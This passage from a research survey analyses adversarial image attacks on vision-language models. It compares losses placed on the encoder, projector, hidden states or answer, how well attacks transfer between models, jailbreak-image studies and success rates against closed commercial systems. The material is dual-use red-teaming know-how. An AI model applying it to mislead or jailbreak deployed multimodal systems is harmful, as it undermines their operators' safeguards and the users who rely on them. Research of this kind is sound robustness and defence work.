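| APGD, loss on the answer | 13.1 | 25.5 | 8.1 | 22.7 |
| Ensemble, loss on the answer | 3.1 | 41.9 | 0.0 | 37.8 |
| VEAttack, 4/255, 100 steps | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| VEAttack, 8/255, 50 steps | 5.5 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 4.1 |

The ensemble attack did the most damage. It reduced the TextVQA score to zero, far lower than VEAttack did, but took about five times as long as VEAttack at 4/255. The paper's advertised eightfold time saving comes from the last row of the table, where VEAttack had twice the perturbation budget and half the steps.

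APGD damaged captions less than VEAttack did, even though it had access to the whole model and the correct captions. In the paper's examples, captions after APGD often kept part of the original, such as "in the water", while captions after VEAttack described something unrelated. One likely reason is that a scene has many correct descriptions, so the model can still produce another when the attack makes one improbable.

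An output loss also ties the image to a task. Mei and colleagues used APGD to compute adversarial images for captioning and for two sets of questions, one of which, OK-VQA, requires outside knowledge. They then tested each group of images on all three tasks.

| How the images were made | COCO captions | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| Answer loss on captions | 13.1 | 45.9 | 25.7 |
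| Answer loss on VQAv2 | 58.5 | 25.3 | 41.7 |
| Answer loss on OK-VQA | 43.8 | 53.3 | 14.6 |
| VEAttack, no task | 7.1 | 38.4 | 21.9 |

On both question sets, attacking the output loss worked better than VEAttack when the attacker had used that set, and worse otherwise. QAVA's test with random questions supports the same conclusion. An attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask therefore loses much of the advantage of attacking the answer.

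Attacking only the encoder also saves memory and time on newer models. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, did this on four open models whose encoders hold between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. It cut memory use on an 80 GB GPU from about 44–47% to 13–16%. An attack on Qwen2.5-VL-3B's encoder took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. Hidden Tail did succeed on the 7B version of the same model with a loss on its output, so that failure doesn't establish a limit of output losses.

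Zini and colleagues' success rates also leave room for an attack that works better than one using an encoder loss. With a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13/255), their untargeted attack succeeded on at least 93% of images for every model. But the targeted attack, which paired 1,000 photographs with random target pictures, succeeded on only 41.2% for Granite Vision, 26.4% for FastVLM, 9.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.0% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling the budget raised the rate on Qwen2.5-VL to 25.0% but changed the others much less.

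The loss may explain part of the weakness, because Zini and colleagues used mean squared error, and Mei and colleagues found Euclidean distance much weaker than cosine on captions. Zini and colleagues also ran only 50 steps. They did not test transfer between models and name it as future work.

### Matching hidden states

A loss on the language model's hidden states is a compromise between the two approaches, because it covers how the model processes the image without requiring a particular answer. Mei and colleagues tried this in an appendix by adding all of LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states to VEAttack's loss on the patch tokens.

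On COCO, the combined loss was slightly weaker than VEAttack alone. It lowered the caption score to 12.3 at 2/255 and 7.3 at 4/255, compared with 10.8 and 7.1 for VEAttack. On Flickr30k, another captioning set, it was slightly stronger, with scores of 10.1 and 5.4 compared with 10.7 and 6.3. The running time rose from about 50 minutes to more than three hours.

The small effect makes sense, because the language model computes its hidden states from the patch tokens. Mei and colleagues plotted the hidden states of the first image token across the language model's layers, and the encoder-only attack had already scattered them widely. A second loss meant to disturb those states further can therefore add little.

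However, the test doesn't cover a loss on hidden states alone, or a targeted loss that matches the hidden states produced by a target picture. Those target states could depend on the question, as the answer does. Mei and colleagues also scored these images only on the surrogate, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer.

### Transfer to other models

Images made with an output loss are much less effective on other models. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, which have the same type of encoder as BLIP-2, and on LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't. They counted any change in the answer to a private question as an untargeted success. By this generous rule, the attack succeeded 53.8% of the time on InstructBLIP, 37.3% on MiniGPT-4 and 10.4% on LLaVA-1.5. InstructBLIP gave the intended answer, "unknown", in only 9.6% of cases, about a tenth of the rate on the surrogate.

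Bai and colleagues then added techniques that help attacks on image classifiers transfer. Random resizing raised the 9.6% success rate to 11.1%, while momentum lowered it to 7.1% and shuffling blocks of the image lowered it to 0.4%. Only replacing the usual loss with the target words' logits (the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities) helped much, raising success to 17.3%. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the target's probability, and its gradient shrinks as p approaches 1. A logit can keep rising, so the attack can keep strengthening the target answer after the surrogate already gives it.

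A shared model family doesn't guarantee transfer either. Zhang and colleagues computed adversarial images on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the images had little effect on the 3B and 32B versions. They suspect this is because the attack exploits special tokens that each model handles in its own way. That wouldn't explain why Gu and colleagues' attack, which aimed for an ordinary answer, also transferred poorly from LLaVA-1.5-7B to the 13B version.

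The largest study of the question is *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024). A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with requests it should refuse. The researchers optimised each image with an output loss over a whole set of such requests and responses, so that one image had to work for all of them. They used more than 40 open models, mostly from the Prismatic family, whose developers had systematically combined various encoders and language models. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, scored the answers.

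Every image worked on its surrogate, usually within 500 steps. On other models the images had little or no effect, even when surrogate and victim shared an encoder or a language model. An image computed on eight models at once worked on all eight and took about as many steps as an image computed on one, but it failed on every model outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested whether adversarial images transferred between models that were near-copies of each other, with the same encoder, original language model and randomly initialised projector.

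| How the victim differed from the surrogate | Transfer |
|---|---|
| Additional training data | Partial: scores rose from about 15% to 40–60%, against 87.5% on the surrogate |
| Two more passes through the same training data | Slight: about 40%, against 30% without an attack |
| An extra first stage that trained only the projector | None |

Adversarial images optimized against eight near-identical models together transferred strongly to a ninth, except when the ninth was the model with the extra training stage. An attacker rarely has eight near-copies of the victim, so this result mainly shows how similar models have to be for an attack to transfer.

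These results are strong evidence against one kind of output-loss attack, but they don't isolate the effect of the stage attacked. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test a feature loss on the same models, and their goal was much harder than causing a wrong description, because the image had to override the model's behaviour across many requests. They also stress that they do not claim transferable attacks are impossible.

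They suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A 20-token text attack has at most around 10^100 variants, while their 512 × 512-pixel images have about 10^2,000,000. With so many options, an optimiser can find an image that works on one model, or even eight, without exploiting anything the models have in common.

The number of possible images can't be the reason by itself, though. M-Attack transferred well with a budget of 16/255, which still allows up to 33 settings for each colour value and around 10^229,000 versions of a 224-pixel photograph. Its loss constrains the image more tightly, because random cropping means every large part has to resemble the target, whereas any change that produces the right words lowers an output loss. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that better constraints or regularisation may be necessary. Gu and colleagues' results support this, since randomly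 shifting attention greatly improved transfer between Q-Former models while the loss was still computed on the answer.

### Gupta's theorem on rotated features

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, which distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal vectors. It argues that attacks on internal vectors transfer only if the two models' vectors are aligned.

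Their theorem starts with a network that turns an input x into H features φ(x) and computes its output as a weighted sum:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

One network has features φ(x) and weights w, and a second has features Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input. For example, suppose the first network has features (3, 1) and weights (2, 0), and the second has features (1, 3) and weights (0, 2). Both outputs are 6. The outputs remain equal if the input changes, but adding (1, 0) directly to each network's features raises the first output to 8 and leaves the second at 6.

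In general, adding a vector d to the features changes the first output by w · d and the second by w · Qd. The two changes agree for every possible d only if

wᵀQ = wᵀ

For a fixed length, the most harmful d points in the same direction as w. The harm to the second network, as a fraction of the harm to the first, is then

R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖²

If Q is a rotation or reflection, R is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. If Q is also chosen at random, R averages zero, and its typical size is

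E|R| ≈ √( 2 / (πH) )

The vectors that LLaVA-1.5-7B's projector passes to the language model have 4,096 numbers each. With H = 4,096, the formula gives √(2/12,868), or about 0.012. On average, then, the second network would suffer about 1.2% as large an effect as the first, and half the time the effect would go in the opposite direction. The chance that the ratio exceeds 0.1 in size is less than three in a billion. (The paper describes the size of the harm as falling exponentially with H. In fact the typical size falls only with the square root of H, and it is the chance of a large ratio that falls exponentially.)

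Experiments on real networks are consistent with this. Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Adversarial changes to the pixels worked almost as well on unseen classifiers as on the attacked ones. Changes added to the vectors at an internal layer worked much less well on unseen classifiers, though those at the first layer they tried sometimes transferred.

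They found the same with language models. They trained 80 vectors to jailbreak one model, then placed them before the text in another model that used vectors of the same size. The vectors rarely had any effect when different developers had trained the two models independently, and the cosine similarity between the models' features was then below 0.05. The vectors did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, where the similarity was above 0.9.

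### Does the theorem apply to adversarial images?

Gupta and colleagues connect this to image attacks by analogy. They argue that a language model's natural input is text and that an image reaches it only as a set of vectors, so changing the image is like tampering with the model's internal state. They say this is why jailbreak images fail to transfer.

The analogy is incomplete because an attacker who submits an image can't insert vectors into the victim. The victim computes its own vectors from the pixels, with its own encoder and projector. Under the theorem, an adversarial image is a change to the input, however the attacker chose it, and such a change affects both networks equally.

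This includes images made with a feature loss. Suppose the attacker chooses a pixel change δ that moves the first network's features as far as possible. If Q is a rotation, the second network's features move just as far:

‖Q⁻¹φ(x + δ) − Q⁻¹φ(x)‖ = ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖

The rotation also leaves cosine similarities unchanged. A targeted attack that uses a reference picture is likewise unaffected. If an image's features match the picture's in the first network, they also match in the second, because the same rotation applies to both sets of features. The attacker gives the victim model only the image, not the target vector from the first network.

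Research on classifiers shows how much this difference matters. The Intermediate Level Attack (ILA), which also used a ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, changed pixels to enlarge a disturbance at an internal layer, and its images transferred to three other networks. Gupta and colleagues added their changes directly at internal layers, and these barely transferred even between copies of one architecture. They also had a different goal, which was to find a single change that turned one class into another. Still, the contrast is what the theorem predicts if we treat ILA as an attack on the input.

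The theorem alone therefore can't explain why Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed to transfer, because those images were also made by changing pixels. An image can fool one model and not another only if the models compute different functions, and computing the same function with different features isn't enough. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

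A more plausible explanation is that the models agree on ordinary photographs, because they were trained to give the same answers, but not on the images an output loss produces. Such a loss can exploit directions in the encoder's features that photographs hardly use, and training doesn't make two models respond alike along those directions. The near-copies are consistent with this, since a little more training weakened the effect.

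In their other test on vision-language models, Gupta and colleagues optimised text suffixes on pairs of Prismatic models and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0 to 100% and seemed higher among models with the same language model. The models received no image, so the test shows that text attacks can transfer between their language components, but not what happens to a change in the pixels as it passes through a model.

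### Whether the projector blocks transfer

Gupta and colleagues mostly blame the projector for failed transfer. They passed 100 CIFAR-10 images through pairs of Prismatic models and extracted features from the encoder, after the projector and in the language model's last layer, but they report similarities only for the last two. After the projector, cosine similarity was low for every pair. In the last layer it was high for models that shared a language model, so the language models seem to realign the features.

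A second measure, Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA), complicates this conclusion. Cosine similarity compares vectors number by number, so it depends on the choice of axes. CKA measures whether two models represent the same images as similar to each other, and rotating all the features doesn't change it. After the projector, CKA was high for some groups of models. The projectors in those groups may arrange the images in much the same way but along different axes, and that difference shouldn't hinder an adversarial image. However, CKA may overstate the agreement because the formula in the paper omits the usual step of subtracting the average vector, so any large component that all the images share would raise the score.

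Training changes only the projector and language model in Prismatic models, so two with the same encoder have identical encoder features. Any difference after the projector must then come from the projector. If the encoders differ, part of the difference already exists before the projector.

Gupta and colleagues tested the projector's role more directly by bypassing it. They added an optimised change to an image's vectors after the projector and gave the result to other models. These changes often transferred. The researchers conclude that the projector stops image attacks from transferring, while the language models are similar enough for changes made after the projector to transfer.

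But an attacker couldn't submit a change of this kind as an image. In LLaVA-1.5, a 336-pixel image has 338,688 colour values, while the projector's output has 576 × 4,096, or about 2.4 million numbers. Most combinations of those numbers don't correspond to any image, and the pixel budget rules out still more. The test shows that the language models respond similarly to the same vectors, but it can't show whether the victim's projector would have blocked the change, because the change bypasses that projector.

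The result also seems to conflict with the idea that attacks on internal vectors transfer only where image features align, since these attacks transferred at a point where cosine similarity was low. The theorem allows for this because its condition, wᵀQ = wᵀ, concerns how the rest of the network uses a change rather than how similar the original features are. Models built on the same language model may use their input vectors in similar ways even if their projectors map the same photograph to different vectors.

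The best evidence that the projector matters remains a pair of models from Schaeffer and colleagues that differed in their training stages. Both began with identical parts, but one had an extra stage that gave its projector a different starting point for joint training, and adversarial images no longer transferred between them. This is only one pair, and the language models could also have developed differently.

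A large enough disturbance in the encoder, however, evidently gets through whatever follows, so projectors don't block adversarial images in general. VEAttack makes its images using only CLIP's patch tokens, yet the same images ruined the captions of both LLaVA-1.5 versions and OpenFlamingo, three models whose connections to a language model were trained separately.

An attack can work on a model whose projector differs from the one used to compute the loss. IPGA computes its loss after a Q-Former, yet it beat MF-it on the two LLaVA models, which have no Q-Former. This doesn't contradict Gupta and colleagues' measurements, because they moved internal vectors from one model to another, while IPGA used its projector only to choose pixels and the victim computed its own features. However, IPGA had the victim's encoder, so its result doesn't show what happens when both the encoder and the projector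 differ.

Gupta and colleagues' measurements could even support placing the loss deeper in the language model. If models' features differ after the projector but are similar in the last layer, hidden states near the answer may be a better place to find what models have in common. However, the similarity was strongest between models with the same language model, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that sharing a language model did little to improve transfer. A fair test would make one set of images by matching the last layer's hidden states to those of a target picture and another by using a loss on the patch tokens, then try both sets on models with other language models.

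## How much of the transfer comes from a shared encoder

An attack computed on a surrogate model's vision encoder must meet two conditions to transfer, which *Grounding-Driven Attack* defines separately. The image must also disturb the victim's encoder, and that disturbance must pass through the victim's projector and language model and change the answer. If both models contain the same encoder, any image that disturbs the surrogate's encoder also disturbs the victim's, so the test measures only the second condition. Much of the evidence for the different stages comes from such tests, even where the researchers call them black-box.

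### Black-box tests with a known encoder

In Cao and colleagues' tests of IPGA and its baselines, the attacker has each open victim model's own encoder and lacks only the rest of the model, although they call the tests black-box. SGHA-Attack's choice of blocks suggests that its tests also gave the attacker the victim's encoder.

AttackVLM probably tested some models that shared the surrogate's encoder and some that did not. It gives detailed results for CLIP ViT-B/32, and if that was the surrogate throughout, UniDiffuser shared its encoder while MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA did not. As one would then expect, matching a target picture raised the CLIP score most on UniDiffuser, by 0.298, compared with 0.105 on MiniGPT-4 and 0.012 on LLaVA.

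The same loss can succeed much more often when the surrogate is the target's own encoder. MF-it, which matches the pooled output to a sentence, succeeded on 3.0% of images against LLaVA-1.5-7B when Xie and colleagues computed the images on CLIP ViT-B/16, and on 37.6% when Cao and colleagues used LLaVA's own encoder. The rates for Chain of Attack were 14.5% and 49.5%. Other differences between the papers may account for part of these gaps.

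### What encoder-matched tests can and cannot show

These tests help explain how the encoder's output affects the answer. For example, they can show that changing the patch tokens degrades LLaVA's captions more than changing the class token does. They also represent a realistic threat, because many open models contain an unmodified public encoder that anyone can download.

Tests in which the surrogate and the victim share an encoder can't show whether a loss exploits something peculiar to that encoder, because any peculiarity of the surrogate's encoder is also present in the victim. A test by Mei and colleagues on image-text retrieval shows how large this problem can be. In retrieval, a model has to find the caption that belongs to a photograph, or the reverse, and an attack succeeds if the correct match no longer ranks first. They compared VEAttack with SGA and DRA, two methods designed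 to transfer between models.

| Attack, all computed on CLIP's vision transformer | Same encoder | ALBEF | CLIP with a convolutional encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 100% | 22.4% | 53.3% |
| DRA | 100% | 27.8% | 64.9% |
| VEAttack | 99.9% | 16.6% | 44.1% |

The figures are for finding captions. The three attacks are practically equal on the surrogate's own encoder, but DRA succeeds more than 1.5 times as often as VEAttack on ALBEF, a model from a different developer with a different design. Testing only on the surrogate's encoder would not reveal this difference.

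### VEAttack on other encoders

The same paper has the most detailed transfer results for an encoder attack. Mei and colleagues computed adversarial images on OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and on two versions of it, TeCoA and FARE, which were trained further on adversarial images with a budget of 4/255 to resist them. The table shows caption scores (CIDEr). The attack budget was 8/255 for the three LLaVA columns and 16/255 for the others.

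| Surrogate | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Images made on standard CLIP ruin the captions of a LLaVA that contains standard CLIP, but have almost no effect on Qwen-VL or mPLUG-Owl2, even with twice the budget. The small drops on those two models may be partly due to chance, because the clean scores come from the full dataset and the attacked scores from a random subset of 500 images. Some attacked scores are even a few points higher than the clean ones, as for LLaVA with TeCoA.

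The middle columns are more surprising. Images made on CLIP fail against FARE, even though FARE has the same architecture, started from the same weights, and was trained to keep its features close to CLIP's. An encoder can therefore be very similar to the surrogate and still resist the attack, if its developers trained it to. MiniGPT-4 lost more than 40% of its score on images made on CLIP, although its EVA-CLIP encoder is a different and larger network. This is possibly because EVA-CLIP's developers started from a model trained to reconstruct CLIP's features.

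Mei and colleagues also tried the reverse direction, using the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL as surrogates with a budget of 16/255. The images worked on the model whose encoder they came from and on nothing else:

| Victim | No attack | Surrogate: mPLUG-Owl2's encoder | Surrogate: Qwen-VL's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 132.3 | 9.1 | 128.3 |
| Qwen-VL | 138.5 | 131.8 | 19.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 115.5 | 114.5 | 119.4 |
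| OpenFlamingo-9B | 79.7 | 84.5 | 86.0 |

VT-Attack failed in the same way. Mei and colleagues suggest that encoders adapted to one large model develop specialised features, and that small encoders may not react to the complicated changes that large ones require. In support, they plot patch tokens from three encoders in two dimensions, and each encoder's tokens form a separate cluster. This is weak evidence, because encoders whose features differ only by a rotation would also form separate clusters, and a rotation doesn't hinder transfer.

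The explanation may also be unnecessary, because standard CLIP is neither unusually large nor adapted to one model, and adversarial images made with it barely affect these two victim models either. Perhaps images made with an untargeted loss on one ordinary encoder, without cropping or a second surrogate, seldom transfer to an encoder with different weights.

### Adversarially trained encoders as surrogates

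TeCoA and FARE are much better surrogates than CLIP for every victim that doesn't contain standard CLIP. Images made with FARE cut MiniGPT-4's score by 91%, mPLUG-Owl2's by 33% and Qwen-VL's by 27%. The MiniGPT-4 score of 8.9 is about as low as the 10.0 VEAttack reached with that model's own encoder, though at half the budget. In the retrieval test, replacing CLIP with FARE raised VEAttack's success rate on ALBEF from 16.6% to 35.4%, above DRA's rate. On the convolutional CLIP, success rose from 44.1% to 55.2%, still below DRA's.

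Mei and colleagues attribute this to the kind of image change needed to attack each encoder. Standard CLIP is sensitive to faint patterns that don't affect other networks, so an attack on it can succeed using only those. FARE's training has made it insensitive to these patterns, so an attack on it must change something it still represents as content. Other encoders probably respond to such changes too. To test this explanation, the researchers measured how far CLIP's and FARE's patch tokens moved over the 100 steps of an attack. Images made by attacking FARE moved CLIP's tokens a long way, starting early in the attack, while images made by attacking CLIP hardly moved FARE's.

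The measurement fits the account except in one respect. Images made on FARE moved CLIP's tokens further than images made on CLIP did, yet they damaged the captions of a LLaVA with CLIP less, lowering the score to 38.7 instead of 3.7. The distance the tokens move is therefore a poor predictor of the damage. Images made on CLIP may move the tokens less but in directions that affect LLaVA's captions more, which would be consistent with the finding that a cosine loss works much better than Euclidean distance on captions.

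Transfer is not symmetrical. Adversarial images made using FARE harm CLIP, but those made using CLIP don't harm FARE. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) reports that success varies widely between pairs of retrieval models, and that good transfer in one direction doesn't imply good transfer in the other. Ranking attacks by their results on a single pair is therefore unreliable.

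A robust encoder protects the model that contains it, but publishing the encoder also gives attackers a better surrogate. Larger adversarially trained encoders now exist, and by the same reasoning they might be even better surrogates.

### The encoder or the language model?

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found that adversarial images transfer better between models whose encoders belong to the same family, and that sharing a language model helps little. They computed the images with an output loss through the whole model, so one might expect the attack to exploit the language model as well.

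Their other experiments also point to the encoder, since much of the attack's effect is evidently already present in the visual features. When they added random noise to adversarial images before LLaVA processed them, the average cosine similarity between the features after the projector and those of the clean image rose from 0.53 to 0.71. The captions and answers recovered to about the level of models with robust encoders. The attacker knew that noise was in use, but this defence doesn't hold against an attacker with full knowledge of it.

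Malik and colleagues also trained LLaVA's projector and language model on adversarial images while leaving standard CLIP unchanged. The model's average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and a strong attack still reduced the score to zero. The same training did help when the encoder was already robust. The later parts of the model apparently can't learn to compensate for a fragile encoder.

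Adding a second, robust encoder doesn't compensate for a vulnerable one either. LLaVA kept a caption score of 93.2 under an attack with a budget of 4/255 when the adversarially trained AdvXL-G was its only encoder. When Malik and colleagues combined AdvXL-G with CLIP, the score under attack was 18.1. The attacker had access to the whole model, so this test doesn't measure transfer, but it suggests that a target model with several encoders could remain vulnerable through its weakest one.

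A shared encoder can be enough for an adversarial image to spoil another model's caption but not to jailbreak that model, which is harder. This could reconcile these results with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, whose jailbreak images rarely transferred even between models with the same encoder.

What counts as an encoder family is less clear. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, examined this using CLIP's vision transformer as the surrogate. They computed perturbations from three starting images: an ordinary photograph, random noise that changed at every step, and the average of all images in the dataset. They then added each perturbation to the real photograph. The noise and the average image contain no recognisable picture, but perturbations computed from them worked as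 well on the surrogate as those from photographs. On ALBEF and TCL, which have other designs, they lost much more of their strength than the perturbations from photographs did. They kept more of it on CLIP's convolutional version.

The two CLIP encoders have different architectures but similar training, so the family resemblance here comes from the training. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in the gradients. They conclude that part of every attack direction reflects the surrogate's own tendencies and not the image, and their method removes that part. If u is the gradient computed on the photograph and b the one obtained from the nearly empty image, the correction is essentially

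u ← u − ( max(u · b, 0) / ‖b‖² ) · b

The maximum makes the correction apply only when the two gradients point partly the same way. The correction is meant to improve transfer without moving the loss to a different stage.

### Where different encoders look

*Grounding-Driven Attack*, first released in February 2026, looks for the cause of failed transfer in the parts of the image that each model relies on. It scores every patch by how much attention a model gives it, then measures how much the top 20% of patches overlap between two models by dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. Two sets chosen at random would score about 0.11, because 4% of all patches would fall in both and 36% in at least one.

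| Compared maps | Overlap |
|---|---|
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.156 |
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.095 |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.112 |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.109 |
| SigLIP and text-guided regions | 0.164 |
| LLaVA and text-guided regions | 0.223 |

Most of these values are close to chance, including the agreement between LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14, even though LLaVA contains a ViT-L/14. The language model apparently doesn't use the regions the encoder emphasises to generate text.

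The text-guided regions come from a technique called Grad-ECLIP. It starts from a caption and computes how much each patch contributes to the similarity between image and caption. If a_i is the class token's attention to patch i in CLIP's last block, v_i the patch's value vector and g the gradient of the similarity with respect to the class token's output, the score is

s_i = a_i · ( v_i · g )

These regions overlap with LLaVA's about twice as much as chance would predict. Masking them also made LLaVA's captions lose more of their key words than masking the same number of random patches did. For SigLIP the advantage is negligible, 0.164 compared with 0.156 for CLIP's plain attention. Grad-ECLIP runs on CLIP, which LLaVA contains, so the better agreement with LLaVA could partly come from the shared encoder. Attention is also only an indirect sign of what a model relies on.

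The attack built on this finding, GDA, is untargeted. It pushes the image away from its caption, pushes all the encoder's final tokens away from their clean versions, and adds a further loss on the patches that belong to each noun in the caption. It also gives text-guided regions a larger share of the budget. With M the map of these regions, R the image's width in pixels and r the share of the budget that the attack spreads evenly, pixel j may change by up to

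ε_j = r·ε + (1 − r)·ε·R² · M_j / Σ_k M_k

So ε is now an average rather than a limit for each pixel. Suppose r is 0.4, ε is 8/255 and the map marks a quarter of the image evenly. Pixels outside the marked region may then change by 3.2/255, and pixels inside it by 22.4/255. VT-Attack, the best competitor, had to stay within 8/255 everywhere. An ablation with an even budget shows how much the uneven budget contributes. All adversarial images in the table were made using CLIP ViT-L/14, and an attack succeeds if the caption no longer fits the clean photograph.

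| Victim | VT-Attack | GDA, even budget | GDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 46.0% | 48.8% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 31.4% | 31.2% | 39.0% |
| InternVL3 | 31.6% | 35.4% | 41.2% |

With the same limit for every pixel, GDA's lead over VT-Attack shrinks to between zero and four points, so most of the gain comes from concentrating the budget. That could still support the theory, since concentrating the budget may help because of the regions GDA chooses. Testing this would require concentrating the same budget on other regions or giving VT-Attack the same map. The larger local changes don't seem to make the image look worse overall. GDA's images had a structural similarity to the originals of 0.916, compared with 0.898 for VT-Attack.

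The advantage was smaller on questions about text in images. LLaVA answered 51.2% of them wrongly without an attack, 61.6% after VT-Attack and 64.2% after GDA.

VT-Attack and GDA both succeeded on 99.8% of images against OpenFlamingo, which contains the surrogate's encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14. Against BLIP-2, which contains EVA-CLIP, VT-Attack succeeded on 27.6% and GDA on 38.6%. The shared encoder may not explain the whole gap, because OpenFlamingo is also a weaker model and may be easier to mislead. LLaVA's rates look low for a model that shares the surrogate's encoder, but LLaVA-1.5 contains the 336-pixel version of ViT-L/14, so the match was only approximate if the surrogate was the 224-pixel version.

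### Does the ranking of stages survive a change of encoder?

*Grounding-Driven Attack* also contains the most relevant comparison. It keeps LLaVA as the victim and varies the surrogate, using four attacks with different losses. One attack lowers the pooled output's similarity to a sentence, and another, Attack-Bard, pushes the image features away from those of the clean image.

| Surrogate | Sentence loss | Attack-Bard | VT-Attack | GDA |
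|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 41.8% | 38.4% | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 28.4% | 21.0% | 28.4% | 36.6% |
| SigLIP | 19.8% | 24.6% | 28.4% | 34.2% |
| DINOv2 | 16.0% | 16.4% | 19.2% | 19.6% |

If GDA is excluded because of its uneven budget, VT-Attack stays ahead by about three or four points with SigLIP and DINOv2 as surrogates. The sentence loss beats Attack-Bard when the surrogate is a CLIP encoder but loses to it by almost five points when the surrogate is SigLIP. (With CLIP ViT-B/16, the sentence loss and VT-Attack have identical figures on every measure in the paper, so one row is probably a copying mistake.) The DINOv2 results are hard to interpret because DINOv2 has no text encoder for computing a sentence loss.

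The ranking of the losses depends partly on the encoder, although the loss that emphasizes patch tokens most still ranks first. The choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice of loss. VT-Attack did 17.6 points worse with SigLIP than with ViT-L/14, while the best and worst of the three losses on ViT-L/14 were 7.6 points apart. At least for GDA, another CLIP model and SigLIP worked about equally well as substitutes for the exact encoder. DINOv2, the only one of the four surrogates trained without captions, did worst.

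Patch tokens also did better in other tests across different encoders, but by a smaller margin than when the encoders matched. FOA-Attack beat M-Attack by only about four points on six open models, and the larger advantage in Hu and colleagues' tests was on segmentation models.

There is less evidence about the projector. IPGA's results on open models come from targets whose encoder matches the surrogate's, and InstructTA's success rate stayed below 5% on LLaVA-1.5, where its Q-Former loss had to transfer from EVA-CLIP. Techniques for improving transfer between image classifiers don't settle the question either. In GDA's experiments, adding Token Gradient Regularization to the sentence loss lowered success on LLaVA from 41.8% to 35.6% and didn't raise it on Qwen2.5-VL or InternVL3.

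### A test that varies only the position of the loss

A fair comparison would use one complete open model as the surrogate, such as LLaVA with CLIP ViT-L/14, because attacking the later stages requires a projector and a language model. Each photograph would have one target picture, and every attack would use the same perturbation budget, number of steps and distance measure. Only the position of the loss would change. It could be applied to a middle block of the encoder, the patch tokens, the pooled output, the projector's output or the language model's hidden states. For a loss on the answer, the target would be a caption of the target picture.

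The victims would use CLIP, SigLIP and EVA encoders, preferably with the same language model and type of projector, so that only the encoder differs between them. One victim should have exactly the surrogate's encoder, to show how much attacks on each stage gain from the match. The test would have to be repeated with SigLIP and EVA as surrogates, since transfer in one direction is a poor guide to transfer in the other. It would also need enough images, because with 1,000 per condition and success rates near 50%, differences below about four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

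None of the studies discussed so far included this test. The surrogate comparison in *Grounding-Driven Attack* comes close, but it uses untargeted attacks on a single victim model, and the methods it compares differ in more than the position of the loss. Hu and colleagues compared depths across encoders, but only with untargeted attacks on segmentation models.

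## What tests on closed commercial systems show

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't say which vision encoders their models contain. An attacker therefore can't deliberately choose the victim's own encoder as the surrogate, and tests on these models come closer than most to measuring transfer between encoders. But researchers run them with different surrogates, target pictures and definitions of success. Four studies used these set-ups:

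| Study | Image pairs | Budget | Steps | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (SGHA-Attack) | 100 | 8/255 or 16/255 | 100 or 300 | GPT-4 decides that the answer matches the target |
| Zhao and colleagues (M-Attack-V2) | 100 | 16/255 | 300 | GPT-6.1 Sol rates similarity to the target, with a threshold of 0.3 |
| The IAU-FOA paper | 1,000 | 16/255 | 300 | GPT-4o rates similarity to the target at 0.5 or more |
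| Cao and colleagues (IPGA) | 500 | 8/255 | 200 | The model gives one particular false answer |

### Pooled output and patch tokens

The largest test is in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026), which introduced IAU-FOA. All four methods below used the same five surrogate models. M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 compute their loss on the pooled output, while FOA-Attack and IAU-FOA add a loss on the patch tokens.

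| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | FOA-Attack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9% | 38.3% | 29.6% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.5% | 45.4% | 35.0% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.5% | 63.0% | 47.4% | 74.4% |
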